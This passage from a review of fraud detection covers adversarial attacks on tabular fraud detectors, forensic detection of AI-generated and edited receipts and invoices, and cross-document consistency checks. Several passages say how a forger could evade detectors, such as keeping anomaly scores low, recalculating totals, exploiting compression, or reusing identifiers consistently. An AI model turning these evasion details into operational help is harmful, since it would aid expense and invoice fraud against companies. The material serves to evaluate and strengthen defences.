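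Results also varied between attacks. On another set of card payments, the trees still had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. The researchers ran HopSkipJump as a partial check, and the two attacks may not have changed the records by comparable amounts. Still, a high score under one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

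In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared rules added at the end with rules built into a black-box attack. They attacked a tree model that detects network intrusions from four fields and was 99.7% accurate on unaltered records.

| Attack | Predictions changed | Time for 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, no rules | 81.8% | 193 seconds |
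| HopSkipJump, records repaired at the end | 42.9% | 196 seconds |
| A2PM, designed for tables | 89.2% | 0.17 seconds |

Without rules to constrain it, HopSkipJump set fields that should be 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739. Repairing the records made them valid, but the detector then caught about half of those it had previously passed. A2PM changes numbers by limited proportions and swaps whole categories for other valid ones. It outperformed both versions of HopSkipJump.

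As on the loan data, a test that adds the rules too late underestimates the attacker. However, A2PM could edit all four fields, so this experiment corresponds to FraudBench's third protocol and doesn't show what an attacker who can edit only some fields could do.

### Learning by repeated attempts

In the black-box attacks above, the attacker can query the model any number of times before committing to a record. A card thief can't do this because, as Lunghi and colleagues observe, every query to a payment system is itself an attempted fraud, and the thief may lose the card if one is refused.

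The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program sets the values of the fields it controls, submits the payment, and receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not. It then shifts towards the values that worked. The attacker needs no transaction data to start.

The researchers compared this with an attacker who draws the controllable fields from a statistical model of ordinary transactions and does not learn from the outcome. This attacker uses a simple form of the approach behind tabular generators. The table shows success rates on simulated card payments.

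| Detector | Fields outside the attacker's control | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Random forest | Card and terminal histories | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | Card and terminal histories | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

Imitation worked well only when the attacker controlled every field. When the attacker could not control the histories of the card and the payment terminal, the success rate dropped from 86% to 26% against the random forest and from 90% to 33% against the neural network. Giving the imitator more than 1,000 example transactions made almost no difference. A better generator of single records would therefore probably not have helped much.

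Learning from the outcomes helped the attacker only against the neural network. Both detectors caught a little over 80% of ordinary frauds, so they would have looked equally good on the usual test. When the attacker had no access to the histories, the random forest let through little more than the 18% of frauds it misses anyway, while the neural network let through nearly all of them.

Random forests aren't always this resistant. In a test on real card data, the attacker couldn't control three quarters of the fields and didn't know most of those. The success rate over 4,000 attempts was 64% against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. The fields in that dataset are anonymised, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker controlled.

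These experiments make learning easier for the thief than it would be in practice. The thief finds out immediately whether each payment worked, and the detector stays the same for all 4,000 attempts. A real company would retrain its detector and might investigate a sudden run of refused payments. The detectors also trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments, which is far from the usual ratio.

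*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses real payment sequences from the payment company Ant International to infer what fraudsters seem to be aiming for, then generates similar sequences for training detectors. Simulations have to assume how fast fraudsters adapt, but data of this kind could show how fast real ones do.

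### How many attempts a fraudster gets

Even 300 attempts is a lot. When the attacker controls every field, 15% of attempts against the random forest succeed, so 300 attempts produce 45 successful payments and 255 refusals. A gang with thousands of stolen card numbers might accept that many refusals, but the three attackers who target companies are in a different position.

An employee who files one claim a month would need 25 years to make 300 attempts. Submitting several items per claim would be faster, but repeated rejections become harder to explain as mistakes. The employee is more likely to use a handful of claims, and no algorithm, to learn a few simple facts, such as the amount below which nobody asks for a receipt.

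An outsider can make many attempts by targeting many companies, but each company has its own suppliers, limits and perhaps its own detector, so what works at one may fail at the next. The outsider would learn faster if many companies used the same software with the same settings. The feedback is also slow and ambiguous, since an unpaid invoice may still be waiting for approval.

For the manager, who can test entries privately without limit, what matters is how closely the private copy matches the auditor's detector.

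### From card payments to invoices and ledgers

None of these experiments attacked a detector of false invoices, expense claims or journal entries. The wider literature also contains little work on attacking fraud detectors. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers describing 61 attacks. Only five of the papers focused on finance, specifically fraud and credit scoring, compared with 19 on cybersecurity.

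Many of the 53 also left out what matters most to a fraudster. Forty-four covered feasibility in some form, but only 13 dealt with all three of uneditable fields, valid values and relations between fields. Fifteen tested whether altered records also fool a different model. Only one measured success by the money a bank lost.

The success rates from card data can't be applied to company records, but an attacker's success probably still depends on how much of the detector's score comes from fields the attacker writes, as it did with loans and cards. If an employee pays in cash and types in the merchant, date, amount and purpose, a detector that uses only those fields is in the same position as the loan model. If the employee pays with a company card, the issuer supplies the merchant, date and amount, and the employee controls little more than the stated purpose.

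If a detector uses only the invoice, an outsider who writes a fraudulent one controls the entire input. Adding the purchase order, the receiving report and the supplier's payment history limits the outsider to editing part of it. A genuine supplier that overcharges can still learn its own payment history and raise its prices slowly to avoid being flagged.

Ledgers differ more from card payments, because their detectors usually have no fraud labels. The manager's aim is to keep the anomaly score s low while still moving the amount that the fraud requires:

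minimise s(x′), such that x′ obeys the posting rules and the amounts add up to the target

The manager can evade some detectors without a search. If the score adds up the rarity of each field, the manager picks the most common value for every field that can change without undoing the fraud. The score only has to be low enough to keep the entry out of the lines the auditor reviews, such as the top 100 of 280,000.

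Unlike card thieves, the manager can often read the data that the detector learns from, because an unsupervised detector often trains on the ledger it examines. The manager could therefore train a private copy on almost the same data. But the manager can't see the auditor's choice of method, settings and encoding, which can matter a great deal. In the tests by Gronewald and colleagues, the encoding alone hid some anomalies. An entry tuned against one detector might be flagged by another, but the work described here includes no figures from real ledgers on how often that would happen.

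## Finding generated and edited documents from the file itself

The detectors described so far treat a record as a row of values. But an invoice or receipt also reaches the company as a file, which can contain traces of how it was made. Document forensics looks for those traces, so it can in principle expose a false receipt even when the merchant, date and amount are ordinary.

### Three kinds of forged file

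An employee who never went to a restaurant can have an image model generate a whole picture of a receipt. An employee who did go and paid $46 can photograph the real receipt and have a model change the total to $146, leaving nearly all of the picture genuine. An outsider may obtain a supplier's real invoice as a native PDF, which is a file that software wrote directly rather than a scan. A native PDF stores text as characters with fonts and positions, so the outsider can replace the bank account number without editing an image.

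Forensic tools look for different traces in generated and edited documents. Many image models work on a small, compressed version of a picture and enlarge it at the end. This leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels that a camera doesn't produce.

A tool looks for a repainted field by checking for a region that differs from its surroundings. A camera leaves a faint noise pattern across the whole photo. JPEG compression leaves its own pattern because it stores the picture in small blocks and discards fine detail. If a forger pastes in digits from elsewhere, their noise and compression history may not match the rest, and their edges or font may look slightly wrong. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIForge-Doc* that AI edits are harder to find because the model creates new pixels with noise close to that of the surrounding area, leaving no copied patch or compression seam.

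A PDF can also contain other signs of an edit. Its metadata often include the program that wrote it and the dates it was created and last changed. Some editing programs add changes to the end of the file and leave the old text in place, so an examiner can recover it. The file may also include only the font characters that the original text used, so a new digit may come from a slightly different font. None of this helps if an outsider writes a false invoice from scratch in ordinary office software, because that file has no earlier version.

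| Trace | Forgery it can reveal | After a screenshot or recompression | After printing and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patterns from enlargement | Generated image, repainted field | Often weak or gone | Probably gone |
| Camera noise | Repainted field | Weaker | Mixed with the scanner's noise |
| Compression history | Repainted field | Partly or wholly overwritten | Gone |
| Mismatched fonts, spacing or edges | Repainted field, edited PDF | Mostly visible | Partly visible |
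| Metadata | All three | Gone from a screenshot, may survive recompression | Gone |
| PDF structure | Edited PDF | Gone once the page is an image | Gone |
| What the text says | All three | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Much of this table is inferred from how the traces arise rather than measured. *DocForge-Bench* (Zhao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes both native-PDF forensics and resistance to printing and scanning as essentially unexplored. Honest employees also send screenshots and compressed photos, so a company can't treat missing traces as a sign of fraud.

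### One changed number on a receipt

Wu and colleagues took 4,061 real receipts and forms in nine languages and changed one field in each, nearly always a number, with one of two image models. The edit typically covered 0.92% of the image. They tested three detectors on 812 of the forgeries and 812 genuine documents. TruFor, a general forensic tool, compares noise and visible content across an image. DocTamper's detector was trained on documents with conventional edits. They asked GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, whether a number had been altered.

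The last two columns of the table give detection rates calculated from the ROC-AUC, assuming that scores for genuine and forged documents follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | ROC-AUC, older forgeries | ROC-AUC, AI edits | Older forgeries caught at a 1% false positive rate | AI edits caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.96 | 0.751 | 56% | 9% |
| DocTamper | 0.98 | 0.563 | 72% | 2% |
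| GPT-4o | Not tested | 0.509 | Not tested | 1% |

If a company received 10,000 receipts and 100 of them were edited, TruFor would flag about nine of the edited receipts and 99 genuine ones.

It is hard to say how much of the decline is due to AI. Both figures for older forgeries come from the detectors' own developers, and TruFor's comes from photographs rather than documents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes a new kind of forgery with a new kind of image. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that unfamiliar documents alone can cause much of the decline. DocTamper's detector had an F1 score for marking forged pixels of 0.914 on its own test set but 0.002 on 35 receipts that people had altered with ordinary image editors.

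The abstract of *AIForge-Doc* also goes too far in calling the forged values "indistinguishable to automated detectors". TruFor's ROC-AUC was 0.778 for edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which made most of the forgeries. It was 0.521 for edits by the other model, Ideogram v2, but the test set had only 85 of those images. TruFor also tended to score altered pixels above unaltered ones, with a pixel-level ROC-AUC of 0.916, although its overall score for the document was much less reliable.

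The choice of fields to alter may have made the task harder for GPT-4o. About a third of the forgeries changed a telephone number or address on a receipt, mostly because the source data had few labelled amounts. Simple arithmetic can reveal a changed price if it no longer agrees with the total, but a changed telephone number contradicts nothing else on the page.

A follow-up study, *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026), used GPT-Image-2, a newer image model from OpenAI. The study included more than 3,000 forged receipts and business forms, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn*. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. TruFor scored 0.599 and DocTamper 0.585. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) examines a similar question for people who check documents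 for a living.

This is better evidence that newer image models make detection harder, because TruFor's score fell from 0.751 to 0.599 on the same general type of document. DocTamper's score was already too low to fall much further. GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of its own fakes as genuine. That figure is hard to interpret without the share of genuine documents it accepted, but it gives little reason to rely on an image model to detect its own fakes.

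The corresponding author of both *AIForge-Doc* and *DocForge-Bench* works for Scam AI, as do two of the second paper's other authors. Scam AI sells detectors for forged documents and also released the set of GPT-Image-2 forgeries. The company benefits if existing detectors look weak, but it has published the datasets, so other researchers can check the results.

### When nearly all the pixels are genuine

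A reviewer who receives a flagged receipt needs to know which part may be forged. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested how well 14 detectors mark the forged pixels in eight sets of documents, including receipts, identity cards and shop signs. They used each detector as its developers released it. Most of the forgeries came from older methods such as copying, pasting and retyping.

The detectors often ranked the pixels well but marked them badly. On one set of altered receipts, a detector called FFDN had a ROC-AUC of 0.904 for pixels. Its F1 was only 0.043 at the standard cut-off, which marks every pixel with a score of at least 0.5. For pixels,

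F1 = 2 × forged pixels marked / (all pixels marked + all forged pixels)

A detector can rank pixels well and still have a poor F1 because the forged area is small. The table shows a hypothetical detector that marks 60% of forged pixels and 15% of genuine ones, applied to two images of a million pixels each.

| | Photograph, 20% forged | Receipt, 0.5% forged |
|---|---|---|
| Forged pixels | 200,000 | 5,000 |
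| Forged pixels marked | 120,000 | 3,000 |
| Genuine pixels marked | 120,000 | 149,250 |
| Precision | 50% | 2% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The detector ranks pixels equally well in both images, but its marks on the receipt are almost useless because so little of the receipt is forged. Rare fraud in a large ledger causes the same problem. In the photo collections that general detectors usually train on, 10–30% of an image is forged. In Zhao and colleagues' document sets, the typical share ranged from 0.27% to 4.17%.

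In the example, a higher cut-off would help because the detector marks too many pixels. Zhao and colleagues report that TruFor behaves this way, marking 15–25% of pixels on documents. But for other detectors, they found that cut-offs between 0.02 and 0.15, well below 0.5, improved results. A lower cut-off marks more pixels, so those detectors must have been marking too few. The small forged area therefore explains only part of the failure. In other cases, scores had probably fallen across the whole page because the documents were unfamiliar to the detector.

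Adjusting the cut-off requires a few labelled documents and no retraining. On one document set, a cut-off chosen from ten examples raised the F1 of a detector called PSCC-Net from 0.104 to 0.255, and one chosen from 200 raised it to 0.319. FFDN's F1 on the altered receipts rose from 0.043 to 0.102, which is still poor. Zhao and colleagues chose most of their eight test cases because adjustment looked promising, but it still made some results worse.

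None of the 14 detectors reached an F1 of 0.3 on at least six of the eight sets. The pixel scores also leave out genuine documents, so they don't measure how many genuine receipts a detector would flag.

*Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) combines a language model with forensic tools and reports an average pixel F1 of 0.365 on two of the same document sets, compared with 0.234 for TruFor and 0.073 for GPT-5.4. But it reports an F1 of 0.061 for TruFor on the altered receipts, while Zhao and colleagues measured 0.664. The two teams may have resized or otherwise prepared the images differently. Because scores for the same detector on the same dataset can differ tenfold, a company can't rely on published scores and would have to test a detector on its own documents.

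### Images generated whole

An image model that generates an entire receipt leaves traces across the whole picture, which gives a detector more evidence. In *TextRich*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,109 images generated by GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones, including receipts, tables, posters, charts and screenshots. They tested five specialised detectors and Qwen3.5-27B, a general model that reads images and text.

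| Detector | Generated images caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 81% | 3.2% |
| FreqNet | 17% | 0.8% |
| SPAI | 14% | 4.0% |
| CNNSpot | 12% | 1.0% |
| UnivFD | 8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, receipts only | 85% | 3.7% |

NPR, which detects the pixel patterns that enlargement leaves, was by far the best specialised detector. But after moderate JPEG compression, it caught almost none of the generated images in any category. Many phones and messaging services routinely compress pictures, so a forger could defeat NPR without trying to.

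The original result may also overstate how well NPR works. All the generated images were PNG files, which keep every pixel, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. NPR could have learned partly from this difference in format, although it did poorly on generated tables even before compression.

Qwen's result on receipts is more encouraging. If 100 of a company's 10,000 receipts were generated and the same rates held, Qwen would catch about 85 of them and also flag about 360 genuine ones. But the real receipts in the test came from a single older collection of scans, and the generated ones were made from written descriptions. Qwen might have relied on differences in style that a forger imitating a particular restaurant's receipt would avoid. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of compression only on NPR, so its effect on Qwen is unclear.

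*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) is more reassuring about passports and identity cards. In its tests, publicly available image models, including Stable Diffusion, Flux and Nano-Banana, reproduced the general appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details. A summary page of the same title from Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, lists unstable lettering, overly smooth textures and a failure to reproduce security features.

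Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forensically convincing forgeries. That may well be right for identity documents, where an examiner knows which materials and security features to expect. A restaurant receipt has no such features, and every restaurant can have its own layout. The study also predates GPT-Image-2. In addition, an edited photo of a real document still shows the real paper and printing everywhere except in the altered field. The study is therefore weak evidence that a company can safely pay against emailed pictures of receipts.

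### Training detectors on documents

Most detectors of generated images are trained on photographs of people, animals and scenery. To measure how much this matters, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, took 545 photographs of documents and 545 other photographs, then made a generated version of each with the same image models and settings. They set each detector's cut-off so that it passed 95% of the real images. One of the best detectors, DDA, caught 73% of the generated photographs but only 59% of the generated documents. Another, B-Free, caught 65% and 51%. Since only the subject differed, documents seem to be harder for these detectors.

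Detectors miss some generated documents partly because, to save computation, they often examine only the centre of a picture, which in a document may contain hardly any text. The detector DDA caught 45% of the generated documents when it examined an area without text and 63% when it examined one with dense text.

Fu and colleagues then built AIGDoc, a larger collection with about 27,000 generated or edited documents. They trained three versions of one detector. The first learned from ordinary photographs and looked at the centre of each image. The second learned from the same photographs but looked at the area with the most text. The third also looked at the area with the most text but learned from about 46,000 photographed documents. In every version, the fake training images were real pictures that part of an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, had compressed and rebuilt. None of the models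 in the table below supplied training images, so each was new to the detector.

The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. Half the images were real and half were fake, so guessing would score 50%. PROBE had the highest average of nine existing detectors.

| Test images | PROBE | Photographs, centre | Photographs, densest text | Documents, densest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by GPT-Image-2 | 51.2 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 83.9 |
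| Generated by Nano-Banana-2 | 63.9 | 59.8 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| Photos edited by FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7 | 51.5 | 58.9 | 93.5 |
| Photos edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 81.8 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| Photos edited by Nano-Banana-2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Digital documents edited by Qwen-Image-Edit | 39.1 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 65.6 |
| Digital documents edited by Nano-Banana-2 | 36.1 | 49.5 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
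| Average of all 17 test sets | 70.2 | 69.5 | 79.1 | 85.3 |

Analyzing the text raised the average by 9.6 points, and training on documents added another 6.2. The gain carried over well to GPT-Image-2, but not to Google's image model Nano-Banana-2. A forger who can choose between the two would use the one the detector misses, so the 85.3% average is a poor measure of security.

The results for digital documents, which were never printed or photographed, matter most for invoices. Training on photographed documents made the detector worse at finding Qwen's edits in digital ones and left it no better than chance at finding Nano-Banana-2's. PROBE did worse than chance, flagging genuine digital documents more often than edited ones. When a company receives a native PDF, the file's structure may therefore be more useful than an image of its pages.

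A far larger training set doesn't remove the problem. In *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used dozens of generators to make nearly 800,000 fake images containing text. Their detector classifies each image as real, entirely generated or edited, and marks the edited areas. Random guessing among the three classes would score about 33%.

| Test images | Classified correctly | F1 for edited areas |
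|---|---|---|
| Familiar generators and types of image | 93.2% | 0.836 |
| New types of image | 94.0% | 0.861 |
| New generators | 80.8% | 0.687 |
| New generators and new types of image | 67.9% | 0.453 |
| Made by hand with commercial software and apps | 61.7% | 0.123 |

New types of image caused no difficulty by themselves, probably because the training set covered so many. New generators made detection harder, and commercial tools made it harder still. Qu and colleagues suggest that these tools use private models and process the result in ways that hide traces. Some of the images had also passed through social media. The test with commercial tools is probably the closest to what an employee with a phone would produce, and the detector could rarely find the edited area in it.

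*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, 95.77% accuracy on a set of GPT-Image-2 images, so that generator's output is not undetectable in general. But the figure covers its images as a group, and the results above show that success with one generator or type of document may not extend to another.

### Reading the text as well as the pixels

Since the words and numbers survive compression and scanning, a detector can also check whether they make sense. This can expose an edit even when the digits look flawless. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that examines both the image and the text before it gives a verdict. In one of its examples, a baseball card shows a batting average of .381, although 135 hits in 480 attempts make .281.

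On the researchers' own collection of altered images, DocShield classified 91.4% correctly and had an F1 of 0.932. The F1 fell to 0.812 without instructions to look for logical errors and to 0.887 without instructions to look for visual traces, so reading the text contributed at least as much as examining the pixels. DocShield was much worse at finding the altered area, with an average overlap of 32% between the area it marked and the true one.

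It also handled poor images better than NPR did. Strong noise lowered its F1 for detection from 0.932 to 0.847, and heavy JPEG compression lowered a combined score for detection, location and explanation from 68.9 to 61.3. It would be slow for a company to use, though, because each high-resolution image takes about 35 seconds on a single graphics card.

DocShield's F1 of 0.994 on a set of altered receipts is weak evidence that it can tell forged receipts from genuine ones. According to Qu and colleagues, the set contains no genuine receipts, so the score doesn't measure false alarms, and a program that called every image forged would score a perfect 1. Two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL, both scored 0.999 on it while marking almost none of the altered areas correctly.

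Most of the DocShield team work for Ant Group, a payments company, as do some of Qu's team. Several of Fu's team work for Baidu. All three teams tested their own systems, as most detector developers do, and DocShield's main result comes from a collection its team assembled.

Zeng, Miao and colleagues report that DocShield raises false alarms on blurry or cluttered documents and misses forgeries that are both visually flawless and consistent. An employee who raises the total on a receipt and changes the price of the meal to match leaves no contradiction on the page, but the restaurant's till and the card issuer still have a record of the original amount.

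## Checking whether records agree with one another

An employee who raises the total on a receipt has to know which other numbers depend on it. To pass comparisons across records, a forger may also need to know what the applicant's other documents contain, which claims the company has already paid, or which people share a bank account. These checks work as well on a forgery typed by hand as on one made by an image model.

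### Sums, tax and dates on one page

For an invoice or receipt, a program reads the text and tests whether

total = subtotal + tax + fees − discount

within a small tolerance. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) adds that the line items should sum to the subtotal and that the invoice date should come before the due date. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives similar equations for other documents. On a payslip, net pay is gross pay minus deductions plus any additions. On a bank statement, each balance is the one before it plus credits, minus debits, plus or minus adjustments.

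Suppose an employee wants to turn a $46.01 restaurant receipt into one for $146.01. Sales tax is 8.25%.

| Line | Genuine | Only the total changed | Everything changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dish | $18.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Second dish | $24.50 | $24.50 | $116.88 |
| Subtotal | $42.50 | $42.50 | $134.88 |
| Tax | $3.51 | $3.51 | $11.13 |
| Total | $46.01 | $146.01 | $146.01 |

The version with only the total changed fails the test. The fully altered version passes, but it requires four edits instead of one, which gives pixel-level tools more to find. The employee also has to explain a dish that costs $116.88. Editing a bank statement takes more work, because changing one deposit means changing every later balance. A forger who writes the document from scratch avoids these problems by calculating the numbers first.

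Genuine documents also fail these tests. Rounding, local tax rules and unusual fees can keep the figures from satisfying a simple equation, and so can a program that misreads a 3 as an 8.

*FinVerBench* (2026) lists similar relations across a company's published accounts. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash flow statement must agree with changes in the balance sheet. A manager with ledger access can easily make false entries that satisfy these relations. The invented $5,500 sale at Printing Plus would raise assets and equity by the same amount, so the balance sheet would still balance.

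### Generated receipts with wrong totals

In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how well arithmetic errors reveal that a receipt was made by AI. They collected 935 generated receipts and 300 real ones. GPT-4o wrote the text of each generated receipt, with eight to ten items, a subtotal, tax and a total. The image model GPT-Image-1 then turned the text into a photograph of a paper receipt. Five models that read images checked every receipt for visual realism, arithmetic and plausible facts, and judged whether AI had made it. Thirty people each rated how realistic about 100 of the receipts looked.

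| Judge | Generated receipts caught | Real receipts flagged | Generated receipts in which the model reported a wrong sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% | 10.4% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% | Not asked |

(The paper calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4, but the identifier it lists is for version 4.6.)

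At these rates, if 100 of a company's 10,000 receipts were AI-generated, Claude would catch about 97 of them and flag 693 genuine ones. Gemini would catch 81 and flag about 228 genuine ones.

People saw the largest difference in appearance between real and generated receipts. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated real receipts 1.87 points higher, compared with 1.38 for Claude and 1.24 for Gemini. Yet they were worse than both models at telling the two groups apart, with an F1 of 0.852 against 0.975 for Claude and 0.890 for Gemini. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to arithmetic errors in the generated receipts, which people notice only if they add up the prices. For example, a subtotal of $24.99 looks as plausible as the correct $24.74.

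The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is unfair to the human participants. The researchers asked them only about appearance, and they typically spent 14 seconds on an image. The participants never said whether a receipt was fake, so the researchers counted any score of 3 or below as a "fake" verdict. If the researchers had counted 4 as well, people would have caught 93% of the generated receipts and had a higher F1 than Gemini, although they would also have flagged 31% of the real ones. The experiment therefore shows that people miss wrong sums when they only glance at a receipt, but not how well they would do if asked to check the sums.

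The error rates are also uncertain because they come from the models' own answers, and the study has no independent count. A model that is inclined to classify a receipt as fake may report errors that aren't there. Grok reported wrong sums in 96% of the generated receipts, but it also classified 90% of the real ones as fake. A program that added up correctly transcribed prices would determine how many sums were actually wrong.

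### When the forger does the sums

The wrong totals come from the way this generator worked, so a forger can avoid them. Zhang and colleagues blame the image model, which draws numbers as shapes and doesn't calculate them. They had asked GPT-4o for correct sums and kept its text, but they don't report checking whether the sums in that text were already wrong. A forger could avoid errors from the image model by using one that copies text exactly, and errors in the text by calculating the totals in a spreadsheet.

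Even with the old generator, the forger could make more pictures and keep the ones that add up. Claude found no arithmetic errors in 2.6% of the generated receipts, and Gemini found none in 13%. At those rates, the forger would need between 8 and 38 pictures on average to get one that passes.

To simulate a forger who fixes the arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues reused their existing receipts and counted a generated one as caught only if the model had also found a factual problem or given it a realism score of 1 or 2. Under this rule, Claude's F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.918 and Gemini's from 0.890 to 0.840.

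This makes the detectors look more robust than they are, because many of the remaining signs are just as easy to remove. Some receipts had placeholder addresses such as "Anytown, USA", which a forger could replace with a real address from the shop's website. Without arithmetic or factual errors to find, a detector can judge a receipt only by its appearance. Claude gave 51.8% of the generated receipts a realism score of 1 or 2, and Gemini gave none a score that low. By the simulation's standard, Claude could then catch at most about half of the receipts, and Gemini none.

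Newer image models produce more convincing images, but there is little evidence about whether the sums in those images add up. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested four models and 136 people on the kinds of photographs people submit in disputes, including receipts. The fakes came from six newer generators. The four models never called a real photograph fake, but across all types of photograph they caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the generator whose images were hardest to detect.

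The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, did better on receipts than on images overall. It classified 90% of receipts correctly, which implies that it caught about 88% of the generated ones, compared with 58% of all generated images. Text may have given it more to check, but Tan and colleagues didn't examine the sums. People made the opposite error, calling 51% of the real receipts fake.

### Names and numbers across a file

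Identifiers such as tax and account numbers also have to agree. Ian Pay of the accountancy body ICAEW suggests checking whether a receipt has the usual dates, VAT number and store number. A forger with one genuine receipt from the same shop can copy most of these. It is harder to keep an identifier the same across a whole file of documents, such as a loan application.

*FCMBench*, a benchmark for models that read credit documents, includes the question of whether several documents belong to the same person in *FCMBench* (2026).

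Professional reviewers of such files often miss disagreements between documents. The October 2026 study *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* started with 47 genuine PDFs belonging to one person, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI coding agents produced 134 forged PDFs by replacing that person's name, address and identifiers with those of three invented applicants, leaving every amount, date and balance unchanged. The researchers knowingly left in the agents' mistakes, such as giving one account two different numbers.

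Three people with experience as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's file. They knew the work was for research, but not that anyone had altered the documents. They returned 132 judgements, of which 115 were "clear". Only 14 judgements (10.6%) named a real sign of the forgery, in each case a mismatched identifier.

| Mismatched identifiers | Documents reviewed | Reviewer named a real sign |
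|---|---|---|
| Within the document | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Of the documents, 101 contained a mismatch or conflicted with another document, and the reviewers reported a mismatch in 14 of them. No reviewer noticed that account numbers on the bank statements differed from those on the payslips. A program could make such comparisons in seconds, although it would have to allow for applicants who have several accounts or have recently moved.

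The documents' appearance did not help reviewers. They thought the transactions or backgrounds on seven savings statements looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. They suspected three other documents only because of features that were also in the originals, such as an account that really was empty.

The study had three reviewers, so the 10.6% can't be taken as a rate for the profession. It included no genuine files, so it can't measure false alarms. A real lender might also have made further checks before approving a loan. The type of document matters too, since most documents without a mismatch were credit card statements. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, or less than five minutes per document. Like *GPT4o-Receipt*, the study comes from researchers at Scam AI, which sells document checks.

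A forger can avoid these mistakes by choosing one replacement for each identifier and using it throughout the file. The researchers didn't test a file forged this way.

### Rules that a language model writes

Each type of document needs its own consistency rules, which somebody has to write. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) had language models write these rules as short Python programs. They worked with a system for checking passports, driving licences and similar documents, using data from a German state police office.

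Some of the system's existing rules are simple. For example, the date of issue can't be in the future. The most complicated rule collects all documents of the same type and tests whether their numbers rise with their dates of issue. A similar rule would suit invoices. Someone impersonating a supplier may not know that its invoice numbers have reached 20,400, and an invoice numbered 1,047 would stand out.

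The researchers trained two small models on the system's code, 35 expert-written rules, and further examples from a larger model. They then described 20 new rules in ordinary language and asked the models to write a program for each one five times. A program counted as correct only if its output exactly matched that of a reference program. The best version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 26% of attempts at the easier rules and 20% at the harder ones. When the researchers corrected for a recurring mistake in one part of the code, these figures rose to 44% and 32%. Llama wrote at least one correct program for 15 of the 20 rules.

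Models with 8 billion parameters are weak by late-2026 standards, so these rates are a poor guide to what a current model could do. The method has a lasting advantage, though, because an expert can read the program before anyone relies on it. The experts supplied the idea for each rule, so the test measured only whether a model could turn an idea into code. It didn't measure whether a model could think of a rule that would catch a new kind of forgery, or how many genuine documents the rules would flag.

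### Duplicates and split invoices

A document with no inconsistencies can still be a duplicate request for payment. The simplest check looks for two invoices with the same supplier, number and amount. It misses a copy in which INV-1047 has been changed to INV-1O47, with the letter O in place of the zero.

*Supervised machine learning techniques for data matching based on similarity metrics* (2020) describes a more flexible approach, in which a program measures how similar two invoices are in each field and a model trained on labelled pairs decides whether they are duplicates. The number of pairs is a problem, since 100,000 invoices form almost 5 billion. A company can reduce the number by comparing only invoices from the same supplier, but this misses duplicates filed under another supplier's name.

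An employee can easily use an image model to make two different-looking receipts for one dinner, so comparing the images is not enough. The merchant, date and amount would still match unless the employee changed them too, which would make the second receipt a claim for an invented expense. Two colleagues who each claim the same dinner would find it harder to avoid a match, because neither can see what the other has submitted unless they cooperate.

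Other details can link claims too. According to Ars Technica's *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports*, detection tools look at repeated server names, times and the employee's travel details. For example, an employee who reuses one template may submit receipts from five cities that all name the same waiter.

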